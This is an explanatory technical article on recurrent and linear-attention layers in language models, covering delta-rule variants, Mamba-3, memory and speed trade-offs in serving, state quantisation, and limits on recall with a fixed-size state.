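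This freedom is limited because decay acts along fixed coordinates, while keys can point in any direction. With the same two decay factors, an item stored under the key (0.6, 0.8) would keep 42% of its value when read with that key. The gates are useful to the extent that training arranges keys so that short-lived and long-lived material are stored in different coordinates.

Separate rates also make parallel training harder. A single decay factor can multiply the dot product afterwards, but separate factors must be applied to each term inside it. Programs usually do this by multiplying the query by the cumulative decay up to the query's position and dividing the key by the cumulative decay up to the key's position. If a factor is 0.5 for 64 consecutive tokens, the program divides by about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which the fast 16-bit formats handle badly. Earlier designs switched to slower, full-precision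 arithmetic for this part.

*Kimi Linear* reduces the problem by restricting the update. In the most general version, the matrix that multiplies the state is a diagonal matrix plus the product of two arbitrary vectors. Kimi Delta Attention ties both vectors to the key k, which cuts the awkward matrix computations within each chunk from four to two and removes three further multiplications. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) explains that this faster program requires the two vectors to match both each other and the direction in which the layer writes. RWKV-7, a related design without that match, needs the slower general program.

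The gates also need parameters. The version in *Super Apriel* (2026) has 32 heads with 128 coordinates each, so it needs 4,096 decay factors per token, where Gated DeltaNet would need 32. To save parameters, the layer compresses the token's vector to 128 numbers and computes all the factors from those.

Zhang and colleagues tested the finer gates in two-layer models that had to reverse a sequence, look up several stored values or simulate stacks. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate of the recurrent layers as the sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026), which adds two further gates to Kimi Delta Attention, reports a similar result in a 340-million-parameter language model, where perplexity was lowest when both new gates had a separate value for each key coordinate. These models are small,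 but the second result comes from ordinary text.

### Erasing at one address and writing at another

Kimi Delta Attention still uses one number, β, to set both how much old content the layer removes under the current key and how much new content it writes (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives the layer separate gates for erasing and writing, so it can remove most of an old value while adding only a little of the new one.

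Even with separate gates, the layer can target erasure only at the key it is writing to. Text often makes stored information out of date without mentioning it in the same terms. If a story says that Anna has moved to Lisbon, the layer may need to write under "Anna's city" and erase what it stored under "Anna's neighbours". In a delta-rule layer, the information about her neighbours stays until it decays or a later token overwrites it.

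Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, added a second address. The layer computes an erase direction e and an erase strength η from the current token, and the update becomes

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ(I − ηₜeₜeₜᵀ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The layer decays the state, erases along e, and then corrects and writes under k. In the two-item example, it could change the 5 to 7 and delete the 3 in the same step. The order matters because erasing after the write could damage the new value.

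Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models with 2.5 billion and 25 billion parameters. Their rule did best among the update rules they compared at both sizes, and the larger model kept its lead on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that the layer used the extra erasure most when ordinary decay was weak, which fits the erasure's intended purpose.

Li and colleagues' evidence that the model learned to separate erasing from writing is less convincing. The erase and write directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.105, but two random directions in 128 dimensions average about 0.07, so unrelated directions would look much the same. The layer also has to compute the stale item's address from the current token, since it can't search its state for outdated items. And each token now requires a second correction to the state,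 which adds computation.

### Mamba-3

Lahoti and colleagues took a different approach with Mamba-3 in March 2026. They kept Mamba-2's additive writes to the state and made three changes based on the theory of continuous systems.

The first concerns discretisation, the conversion from continuous time to tokens. It involves an integral: the total input that the state absorbs between the previous token and the current one. The code for Mamba and Mamba-2 estimates this integral from the current input alone. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the inputs at both ends of the interval:

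hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)ΔₜaₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + λₜΔₜBₜxₜ

The decay factor aₜ is still exp(ΔₜAₜ). The layer computes the weight λₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λₜ = 1, the formula reduces to Mamba-2's. When λₜ = ½, it is the trapezoidal rule from calculus, which is why the method is called "exponential-trapezoidal".

In theory this is more accurate, because the error of one step shrinks with the cube of the step size instead of its square. But that holds only if λ stays close to ½, and Lahoti and colleagues got better results when they let it vary freely. The main benefit therefore seems to be that each write now includes part of the previous token, rather than numerical accuracy. Mamba and most later recurrent layers do this mixing with a separate short convolution. In models of 440 million parameters, the new formula together with constant terms added to B and C lowered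 perplexity from 16.68 to 15.72. Putting the convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85, so Mamba-3 omits it.

The second change makes the state transitions complex-valued. A real decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink a number in the state. A complex factor acts on a pair of numbers and can also rotate the pair by an angle, which in Mamba-3 depends on the token. Suppose the layer rotates the pair (1, 0) by 180° whenever a switch flips. The pair becomes (−1, 0) after one flip and (1, 0) again after two, so the state always shows whether the switch is on. S4 had complex transitions too, but Mamba dropped them because they didn't seem to help with language. Lahoti and colleagues brought them back for tasks like this one, where the model has to track a series of changes.

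The program can rotate B and C instead of the state itself. The output at token t depends on the total angle between each earlier token s and token t, which is the difference between the running totals at those two tokens. The program therefore rotates each B and each C by the running total at its own position, and the totals affect their product only through their difference. Many transformers encode word order the same way, using rotary position embedding, except that their angles depend only on position.

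The third change gives each head several inputs and outputs per token. In Mamba-2, a head adds one product, Bₜxₜᵀ, to its state at each token and reads the state with one vector, Cₜ. In the multi-input, multi-output version of Mamba-3, a head adds four such products and reads with four vectors. The state stays the same size, so it has no more room for items, but the layer does more computation with it at each step.

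### Designing for decoding

This third change uses arithmetic capacity that graphics processors otherwise leave idle when a model generates text. For every new token, each recurrent layer has to load its state from memory, but it does little arithmetic on that state. Lahoti and colleagues count about 2.5 operations per byte for a Mamba layer, while an Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 in the time it takes to move one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during this step. Serving many users together doesn't help, because every conversation has its own state. Up to a point, extra arithmetic on a state already loaded takes almost no additional time.

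During training, by contrast, the processor handles thousands of tokens in large matrix multiplications and has little idle capacity. With four inputs and four outputs, each output depends on every input, which would mean sixteen times as much work within a chunk. Shorter chunks reduce the total increase to about four times, and Mamba-3's four-input program ran about half as fast as the single-input version. In decoding, one step for a batch of 128 sequences took 0.179 milliseconds instead of 0.156. The change improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 10.35 to 10.24.

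*Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by the designers, explains why they accepted that trade. In 2024 they assumed that training was the main bottleneck, so they simplified Mamba-2 until it trained two to eight times as fast as Mamba. Since then, generating text has taken a growing share of the computation, because reinforcement learning requires models to produce huge numbers of trial answers and coding agents write far more text than chatbots did. A layer that decodes efficiently can therefore be worth a longer training run. Fast training may still be the right priority for a model that few people will use.

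### Rotation with the delta rule

Mamba-3 can rotate its state but can't overwrite a single item, while standard delta-rule layers can overwrite an item but can't rotate the state. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that Kimi Delta Attention can do both if two of its parameters, β and the decay factors, have a wider range. At β = 2, the bracket I − βkkᵀ reverses the sign of the component along k instead of removing it, which is a reflection. If the decay factors can be negative, a factor of −1 provides a second reflection, and the two reflections together make a rotation. With two coordinates, for example, decay factors of −1 and 1 and a key at 45° rotate the state by 90°.

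Gated DeltaNet can't do this in one step, because its single factor scales all coordinates equally. Siems and colleagues report that the wider ranges reduce training speed by only 3–4%. The new version did about as well as the original on ordinary language modelling, so its advantage is limited to tasks that require the model to keep track of changes.

The table compares how each rule can change the state with one token. R is a rotation, and the other symbols are defined above.

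| Layer | New state | Forget | Overwrite | Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | Nothing | No | No |
| Mamba-2 | αS + vkᵀ | Everything in the head, at one rate | No | No |
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Only what is stored under the current key | The current key's value | No, but it can reflect if β may reach 2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Everything in the head, at one rate | The current key's value | No, but it can reflect if β may reach 2 |
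| Kimi Delta Attention | SD(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Each key coordinate at its own rate | The current key's value | Only with negative decay factors and β up to 2 |
| Erase-then-Delta Attention | SD(I − ηeeᵀ)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Each key coordinate at its own rate, plus one chosen address | The current key's value | Only if η and β may both reach 2 |
| Mamba-3 | αSR + writes from the current and previous tokens | Everything in the head, at one rate | No | Yes, in pairs of coordinates |

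## How much time and memory do they save?

A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token, while attention does more work per token as the text gets longer. How much this saves depends on the phase. In training and prefill, the processor handles many tokens at once, and its speed is usually limited by arithmetic. In decoding, it handles one new token per text at a time, and its speed is usually limited by how fast it can move data to and from memory.

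### What the formulas predict

For a text of n tokens, an attention head with vectors of d numbers compares about n²/2 pairs of tokens. Each pair takes about 2d operations for the dot product and another 2d to add the weighted value, for a total of about 2n²d. For a Mamba-2 head with a d × d state, Lahoti and colleagues count 8nd² operations when the program works in chunks of d tokens.

| | Attention head | Recurrent head |
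|---|---|---|
| Prefill: operations for the whole text | 2n²d | 8nd² |
| Decoding: numbers moved per new token | 2nd | 2d² |
| Numbers kept between tokens | 2nd | d² |

Computing gradients during training roughly triples both figures in the first row. In the second row, attention reads all its keys and values, while the recurrent head reads its state and writes it back.

With d = 128, the attention head and the recurrent head need the same number of operations at 512 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the attention head needs 64 times as many as the recurrent head. During decoding, the recurrent head moves less data than the attention head from the 129th token on. But the formulas leave out the feed-forward networks and the other parameters, which add the same number of operations and the same data movement in both designs.

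### A memory example

Consider a transformer with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, that uses 2 bytes per number. (Many transformers let several query heads share one key-value head, which keeps the cache smaller.) Each token adds 8 keys and 8 values per layer, so the cache grows by

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 32 layers = 128 KiB per token

At 1,048,576 tokens the cache takes 128 GiB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100.

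A recurrent layer with 32 heads, each with a 128 × 128 state, needs 1 MiB for its state. Replacing all 32 attention layers with such layers therefore takes 32 MiB at any sequence length. The transformer's key-value cache reaches that size after 256 tokens. A hybrid that keeps 8 of the 32 attention layers and replaces the rest needs 32 KiB per token plus a constant 24 MiB.

| Tokens | Transformer | Hybrid | Pure recurrent model |
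|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 MiB | 56 MiB | 32 MiB |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 1.02 GiB | 32 MiB |
| 1,048,576 | 128 GiB | 32.02 GiB | 32 MiB |

The hybrid's memory still grows with the text, but at a quarter of the transformer's rate. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report a cache up to 75% smaller for Kimi Linear, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. SGLang, an open-source project for running language models on servers, reports that Kimi K3's cache takes 27 KB per token and would take 105 KB if all 93 layers used attention. K3's recurrent layers add about 54 MB per request on each of eight processors, as much as the cache for 2,000 tokens.

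### Measured speed

In 2023 Gu and Dao reported that Mamba generated text with up to five times the throughput of a transformer of similar size. Throughput is the number of tokens generated per second across a batch, the set of texts a processor handles together. Mamba has no KV cache, so it had memory free for much larger batches. Transformers now have smaller caches because their heads share keys and values, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

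Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear has up to six times the decoding throughput of a comparable full-attention model at a million tokens. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives the underlying times as 1.84 milliseconds per token for Kimi Linear and 11.48 for the full-attention model. Keeping a quarter of the attention layers can speed up a step at most fourfold, so the smaller cache can't explain the whole gain by itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the larger batches that the smaller cache allows. The gain is smaller in prefill, where the two models were about equally fast at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and Kimi Linear was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 and 2.9 times as fast at a million.

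Lahoti and colleagues timed a Mamba-3 model with 1.5 billion parameters against a transformer, Llama-3.2-1B, on one H100 with a batch of 128 texts. The transformer ran in vLLM, another widely used serving program. Each model read a prompt and then generated a continuation of the same length. The table gives the time in seconds for the whole batch.

| Prompt length | Transformer, prefill | Mamba-3, prefill | Transformer, prefill and decoding | Mamba-3, prefill and decoding |
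|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.45 | 4.39 |
| 2,048 | 1.08 | 2.02 | 20.37 | 17.57 |
| 4,096 | 2.08 | 4.01 | 58.64 | 35.11 |
| 16,384 | 12.17 | 16.22 | 976.50 | 140.61 |

Mamba-3 was barely faster than the transformer at 512 tokens, 1.7 times as fast at 4,096 and almost seven times as fast at 16,384. At the longest length, the transformer ran out of memory on a batch of 128 texts, so Lahoti and colleagues timed 16 texts and multiplied by eight. The comparison is reasonable because someone with a single H100 would have to run the batch in eight rounds.

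Mamba-3 took longer than the transformer to prefill at every length tested. It had roughly 20% more parameters, but that explains only part of the gap, since it took about twice as long at lengths up to 4,096 tokens. From 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, however, the transformer's prefill time rose almost sixfold, while Mamba-3's rose fourfold.

### Why the state becomes a bottleneck

Measurements differ from the formulas partly because, on short inputs, most of the time and memory goes to parts of the model that both designs share. Serving many users at once creates a different problem, because the whole batch shares the model's parameters but the processor has to read and write a separate state for each text.

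*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) calculates the memory traffic for Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter hybrid with 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. The model stores its states in 32-bit numbers, so each Mamba-2 layer needs 4 MiB of state per text. Reading and writing the states in all 40 layers moves 320 MiB for each generated token. Each attention layer caches only half a KiB per token of text, and decoding reads this cache without rewriting it. The eight attention layers therefore move less data than the Mamba-2 layers until the text reaches about 80,000 tokens. With a batch of 256 texts, the states alone account for 80 GiB of traffic per decoding step.

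On an Nvidia B300, the recurrent layers were the slowest part of the model up to about 100,000 tokens. Liou and colleagues think attention became slower than them later than 80,000 tokens because engineers have put more effort into optimising attention programs. So recurrent layers, which are supposed to be fast, can take the most time at ordinary lengths and large batches.

### ReplaySSM

Standard decoding writes the new state to memory after every token, only to read it back for the next one. Liou and colleagues, who work at Princeton and Nvidia, avoid most of these writes. Their program keeps an older copy of the state, the checkpoint, and a small buffer with the inputs of the tokens since then. For Mamba-2, after h tokens, the current state is

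S = γS₀ + Σⱼ γⱼvⱼkⱼᵀ

where S₀ is the checkpoint, γ is the product of all h decay factors, and γⱼ is the product of the decay factors after token j.

For example, suppose the state is a single number, the checkpoint is 12, every decay factor is 0.5, and the next two inputs are 4 and 2. The standard method computes 0.5 × 12 + 4 = 10, stores it, and then computes 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7. ReplaySSM leaves the 12 in memory, buffers the 4 and the 2, and computes 0.25 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 7.

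The program works as follows:

1. For each new token it adds the decay factor, key and value to the buffer.
2. It reads the checkpoint and the buffer and computes the output from them.
3. When the buffer holds 16 tokens, it merges them into the checkpoint, writes the new checkpoint to memory and empties the buffer.

Over 16 tokens, both methods read the state 16 times, but the standard method also writes it 16 times while ReplaySSM writes it once. Including buffer traffic, ReplaySSM moves 58% as much data as the standard method in Nemotron 3 Super. The outputs are the same apart from rounding. For Gated DeltaNet, the buffer holds the layer's corrections to the state rather than the raw values, because each correction depends on what the state returned at that moment.

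Liou and colleagues compared ReplaySSM with vLLM's standard method, after tuning vLLM for each model. At batch size 256 on an H100, a complete decoding step was 1.47 times as fast with ReplaySSM in a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 and 1.27 times as fast in Qwen3.5-4B. On a B300, it was 1.42 times as fast in Nemotron 3 Super and 1.20 times as fast in the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. For a single text, ReplaySSM was 1–4% slower, because moving the state wasn't the bottleneck. The gain also shrinks for very long texts, where attention takes most of the time.

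*KVBuffer* (2026) describes a related method for serving these models. With buffering, the model still reads its full state once per token. *SketchSSM* (2026) proposes reading from a smaller summary instead, while still writing to the full state.

### Storing the state with fewer bits

Storing each number in the state with 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 also reduces traffic. Rounding is riskier here than in a KV cache, because the program rounds each key or value once but rounds the state at every step, and each error carries into later states until it decays. If the decay factor is 0.999 and every rounding errs slightly in the same direction, the total error grows to a thousand times that of one step. The heads whose state decays most slowly hold the oldest information and accumulate the most error.

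Stochastic rounding keeps rounding errors from consistently going in the same direction. A value 30% of the way from one storable number to the next is rounded up with a probability of 30% and down otherwise, so the errors average out to zero. They still add random noise to the state.

Liou and colleagues break the loop by storing the checkpoint twice, once in low precision and once in higher precision. The program reads the low-precision copy to compute outputs and uses the higher-precision copy only when it merges the buffer, about every 16 tokens. An error in the low-precision copy affects the outputs only until the next merge.

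They tested this on the same four models. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a 32-bit state. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and MATH Level 5 tests difficult competition problems.

| Stored state | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit copy | −0.24 | −1.05 | +0.01 |
| One 4-bit copy | −5.88 | −13.05 | −10.92 |
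| 4-bit copy for outputs, 16-bit copy for updates | −0.15 | −2.36 | −0.10 |

A single 8-bit copy was accurate enough, so the second copy is useful only at 4 bits. The averages depend heavily on the smallest Nemotron, which lost 42 points on MATH with one 4-bit copy and almost 7 on GPQA-Diamond with two. The three larger models stayed within about 2 points of the 32-bit results with two copies. Reading the state at 4 bits made the state computation in Mamba-2 layers 3.3 times as fast as with a 32-bit state, at batch size 512.

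A single 4-bit copy lowered scores mostly on questions that needed long answers. On GPQA-Diamond, Nemotron 3 Super lost at most 2 points on the half of the questions that needed shorter answers, but 21 and 28 points on the two quarters that needed longer ones. Part of the loss came from answers that never finished. Across the whole benchmark, 21% of this model's answers hit the length limit, compared with 6% for the 32-bit state. When prompts were about 130,000 tokens long and answers were short, every setting scored within 0.3 points of the 32-bit state, because the models computed the state at full precision during prefill. A test with long documents and brief answers would miss the problem.

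### Undoing rejected tokens

Servers often speed up text generation with speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the draft has eight tokens and the large model accepts three, the server has to undo the effects of the other five.

To discard rejected draft tokens, an attention model only has to drop their keys and values from the cache. A recurrent layer has already mixed the tokens into its state, and there is no efficient way to reverse the update. A delta-rule write at full strength destroys the old value under its key. vLLM therefore saves a copy of the state after every draft token and restores the one from the last accepted token. Saving these copies uses memory bandwidth, which is already scarce. In Nemotron 3 Super at batch size 256, checking eight draft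 tokens took the recurrent layers 4.7 times as long as an ordinary step.

ReplaySSM handles this with almost no extra work, because it keeps the draft tokens in a buffer and can discard the rejected ones before merging anything. Checking eight tokens took about 0.9 to 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step. At batch size 512, with four tokens per check, the complete system generated 1.85 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's speculative decoding on Nemotron 3 Super, and 2.10 times as many on the large Qwen3.5. At this batch size, vLLM's speculative decoding on Qwen3.5 was slower than decoding without speculation.

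For a single user, the copies matter little and speculative decoding works well on hybrids. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that speculative decoding raised Kimi K3's speed for one request from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300 processors.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a version of ReplaySSM that made room for several times as many simultaneous requests but didn't shorten the decoding step. This version updates the stored state after every check instead of waiting for a full buffer, so it loses part of the saving in traffic. LMSYS also describes a bug in an early version, which recalculated the decay factors with a slightly different formula when it replayed the accepted tokens. The state gradually drifted from its proper value, even though every output looked correct.

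### Reusing the start of a text

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, a code repository or the conversation so far. Servers save the results for this shared beginning, called a prefix, so they don't have to process it again. Coding agents rely heavily on this technique, called prefix caching, because they send a long and growing history with every request.

A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token, so any request with the same beginning can reuse them. A state is valid only for one position. *HiState* (2026) gives an example in which the server has the state after token 7, but a new request matches the old text only up to token 5. The server can reuse the stored keys and values for tokens 0 to 5, but not the state, because it also contains tokens 6 and 7. Unless the server saved an earlier state, it has to run the first six tokens through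 the model again.

Saving a state at every token would solve this, but states are too large. For Kimi K3, a million states would take 54 TB on each processor, compared with 27 GB for the attention cache. Servers save a few states and recompute from the nearest one. According to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), SGLang saves one every 8,192 tokens by default. vLLM always keeps the state at the end of a prompt, where the next turn of a conversation will continue. It can also save states at regular intervals, and it saves one at the end of any other prefix once a second request shares it.

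This compromise causes a moderate amount of recomputation. *FrontierReplay* (2026) measured it on four public workloads with vLLM's default settings. The server recomputed 2–8% of the reusable tokens with Qwen3.5-9B and 6–20% with Falcon-H1-7B, whose saved states are further apart. *FrontierReplay* reduces this recomputation by logging the inputs to the recurrent layers, so that the server can later rebuild the state at the exact position it needs without running the rest of the model. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) instead chooses more carefully where to save states. These methods are workable, but none is as simple as reusing a KV cache.

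### Sparse attention as a rival

Designers can also reduce the computation attention requires without using a recurrent state. In sparse attention, each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, uses a small scoring network to select 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, then runs the compute-intensive attention step on only those.

In the memory example, full attention at a million tokens reads 128 GiB for every new token. Sparse attention that selects 2,048 tokens per layer reads 256 MiB, plus whatever its scoring network reads. The pure recurrent model moves 64 MiB. Sparse attention therefore provides most of the recurrent model's speed gain over full attention, although the scoring network's work still grows with the text because it must process every earlier token.

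Sparse attention saves no storage, however. A later token may attend to any earlier one, so the model keeps the full 128 GiB cache, and the cache's size still limits how many long texts a server can handle at once. Sliding-window attention does limit storage, but it loses direct access to everything outside the window. Sparse attention's cache still has separate entries, so the server can drop rejected tokens and reuse any shared prefix without saved states.

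A recurrent layer selects what to keep as it processes each token, whereas sparse attention keeps every token and selects which ones to read at each step. A token skipped at one step can therefore still be read later. A hybrid can use sparse attention in its remaining attention layers, which then read less of their cache, but the cache takes up as much memory as before.

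## What does a fixed-size state lose on long inputs?

To copy a text from memory, a model has to store enough information to tell that text apart from every other text of the same length. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different texts of L tokens, so a state needs L log₂ V bits to distinguish them all. A pure recurrent model's state has a fixed number of bits, so every such model must fail to copy at some length.

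### Copying

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into a theorem. After the model has processed a text, its copy can depend on that text only through the state. A state of b bits has 2^b possible values, so the model can produce at most 2^b different copies. If all texts of length L over an alphabet of V symbols are equally likely, the model copies at most a fraction 2^b / V^L of them correctly. For example, an alphabet of two letters allows 1,024 texts of length 10, and a model with an 8-bit state can reproduce at most 256 of them. Extra parameters don't raise this limit, because they are the same for every text.

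A transformer avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. At each step, it finds where the last n tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them. This method fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the text. In 300 random letters, the chance that any run of five letters repeats is below 1%.

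They also trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When the models were trained on strings of at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. The transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, and one with a specially designed position encoding still copied almost perfectly at 1,000 letters.

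Models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave them a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of their own size. Mamba could copy moderately long passages of English, but when the researchers shuffled the words, the largest Mamba model failed on every string of 300 tokens. Ordinary English is predictable, so a model can store it in fewer bits, and shuffling removes much of that advantage.

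These experiments date from February 2024 and used the first version of Mamba, without any attention layers.

### Recall in ordinary text

Predicting ordinary text often requires a smaller version of the skill needed to copy random letters. If "Tim Rice" appears in an article and "Tim" appears again later, the model can predict "Rice" by looking up what followed "Tim" earlier. Researchers call this associative recall.

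In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by training 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They singled out tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text but rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and its alternatives. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, an alternative with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a worse 3.43.

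The 82% figure is still widely known, but it doesn't apply to current recurrent layers. That study compared transformers with H3, Hyena and an early RWKV, which mix tokens using patterns fixed in training, and it didn't include Mamba.

Arora and colleagues also designed multi-query associative recall, a synthetic test that later papers have used heavily. The model reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, then gets the keys again in a different order and must give the value for each. Earlier versions of the test required the value of only one key per text, and attention's rivals passed them easily. With many keys, the rivals needed vectors about as wide as the text was long, while attention succeeded with vectors of 64 numbers at every length tested.

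*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) repeated the measurement on ordinary text with newer layers, in models of about 340 million parameters. It compared softmax attention with DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated Linear Attention (linear attention with a learned decay). All four were worse than softmax attention at recalling rare pairs. On all other tokens they were close to it, and Kimi Delta Attention was slightly better. Recall tokens made up 1.7% of the text. Weighting the reported differences by token count suggests that recall explains at most about a fifth of the total gap for the three layers that trail attention overall.

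The recurrent models' remaining weakness is clearest when a rare token appears for the second time, at least 512 tokens after the first, and follows the same token as it did the first time. In that case, the transformer gave the correct token a probability about 1.7 to 2.3 times as high as the recurrent models did. When the preceding token was different, the transformer's probability was at most about 1.2 times as high.

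A question-answering test gave a similar result. Lindqvist and Orvieto edited documents to contain a new answer, then checked whether models gave it. When asked the original question, the transformer gave the new answer in 16.4% of cases and Kimi Delta Attention in 14.4%. When the prompt repeated the four words that came just before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. The transformer's attention is better at following an exact cue, but the transformer still rarely gave the new answer to the original question, even with the full text available.

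### How much can a state hold?

The pure recurrent model in the earlier memory example has a state of 32 MiB, or about 268 million bits. Each random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the counting argument would allow the model to copy more than 15 million of them. Real models fail on much shorter texts. Jelassi and colleagues noticed that the larger Mamba models they tested couldn't copy texts that their states had enough bits to store.

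This is partly because recurrent layers can't use every bit of their state. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) analyzed small Mamba models trained on associative recall and found that they use a kind of hashing. The layer compresses each token into a short vector that is nearly perpendicular to the vectors of other tokens. A query then returns the right value plus a small error from each of the other stored key-value pairs. These errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only in proportion to √F for F pairs, and it shrinks as the state gets larger.

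The state has to grow in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of facts doubles the required state size, and so does going from a vocabulary of a thousand tokens to one of a million. Koren and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no other scheme can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor.

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured that constant for linear attention. A state of S numbers held about S/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and S/36 with 32,768. Half of the tokens in the smaller vocabulary were values, so recalling one takes 12 bits. The state therefore held about 0.4 bits per number, although a number usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory.

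The S/36 rule predicts that a single layer of the size used in the paper's language models can hold about 3,600 pairs. In a test of this prediction, single layers were trained directly on the task. Given 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token text, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention 3,018. A whole model has many such layers, so the state's limited capacity can't explain why a pretrained model does badly with a phone book of 70 entries.

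Some of the state isn't available for long-range storage. Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, found that every released Mamba-3 model they studied has early heads whose memory fades within two tokens. Many of these heads mainly pass along the previous token, which is useful but stores nothing for later.

Ordinary training also rewards recall only weakly. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, standard language-model training taught the transformer to copy from its input but didn't reliably teach a linear-attention model to do so. After additional training on copying, the same linear-attention model reproduced long passages accurately. In another experiment, during the last 20% of ordinary training, they repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context. Together, these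 changes closed the long-distance recall gap to a transformer with standard training, but made general language modelling slightly worse. The architecture, state size and number of training tokens stayed the same.

*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence from a very different task, in which models read the rows of a table and predict missing entries. It shows that directly optimising the state, without enlarging it, gives better predictions than softmax attention. A good state of this size therefore exists, but the recurrent models don't reach it by reading the rows.

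### When the model notices too late what matters

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two pretrained Mamba-2 models, one with 8 billion parameters from Nvidia and one with 7.3 billion from Mistral. The prompt named a person, listed a phone book and then asked for that person's number. Accuracy declined steadily as the phone book grew, even though capacity should hardly matter when the question comes before the text. A model given the name first can ignore the other entries and keep just ten digits.

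The researchers then added the word "target" in front of the correct entry, which more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books.

Each Mamba layer controls how much it stores and forgets through a step size, which it computes from the current token's vector alone. A digit starts with the same vector no matter whose number it belongs to, so a layer can give it a large step size only if earlier layers have recorded in its vector that the entry matches the name in the question.

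Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the layer where this information appears. With the word "target", it was present after one or two layers. Without it, the classifiers' accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes reflected the information several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it with the wrong step size.

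Classifiers like these can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the step sizes directly. They recorded the step sizes for the ten digits in the run with "target" and inserted them into the run without it, which raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with "target". The opposite swap lowered accuracy to the level of the run without it. Multiplying the step sizes of the right digits by a constant made retrieval nearly perfect, and shrinking them brought accuracy close to zero.

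This is good evidence that the gates cause the failure in this task. It is less clear whether the architecture or the training is at fault, and Yarden and colleagues leave that question open. Jelassi and colleagues had trained much smaller Mamba models specifically on lookup with the question first, using strings of up to 30 tokens, and those models handled longer strings perfectly. So selection can work when models are trained on a task that requires it. Yarden and colleagues also tested only Mamba-2, so delta-rule layers, which can overwrite one item at a time, may behave differently.

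### Which kinds of retrieval does each design learn?

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers, pure recurrent models and hybrids, all with 150–160 million parameters, on two synthetic tasks. In the first task, the model reads up to 100 tokens, receives a pair of tokens from that text and has to output the three tokens that followed the pair. In the second, it reads 200 tokens, receives one of them and has to output its position, using a separate set of tokens that stand for positions.

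| Test | Mamba and Mamba-2 | Transformer with rotary positions | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output what followed a pair | Need about ten times as many training examples as the best hybrids | Falls in between | Learns fastest |
| Give a token's position | Fail within 20 million examples | Needs about 7 million examples | Needs about 12 million examples |
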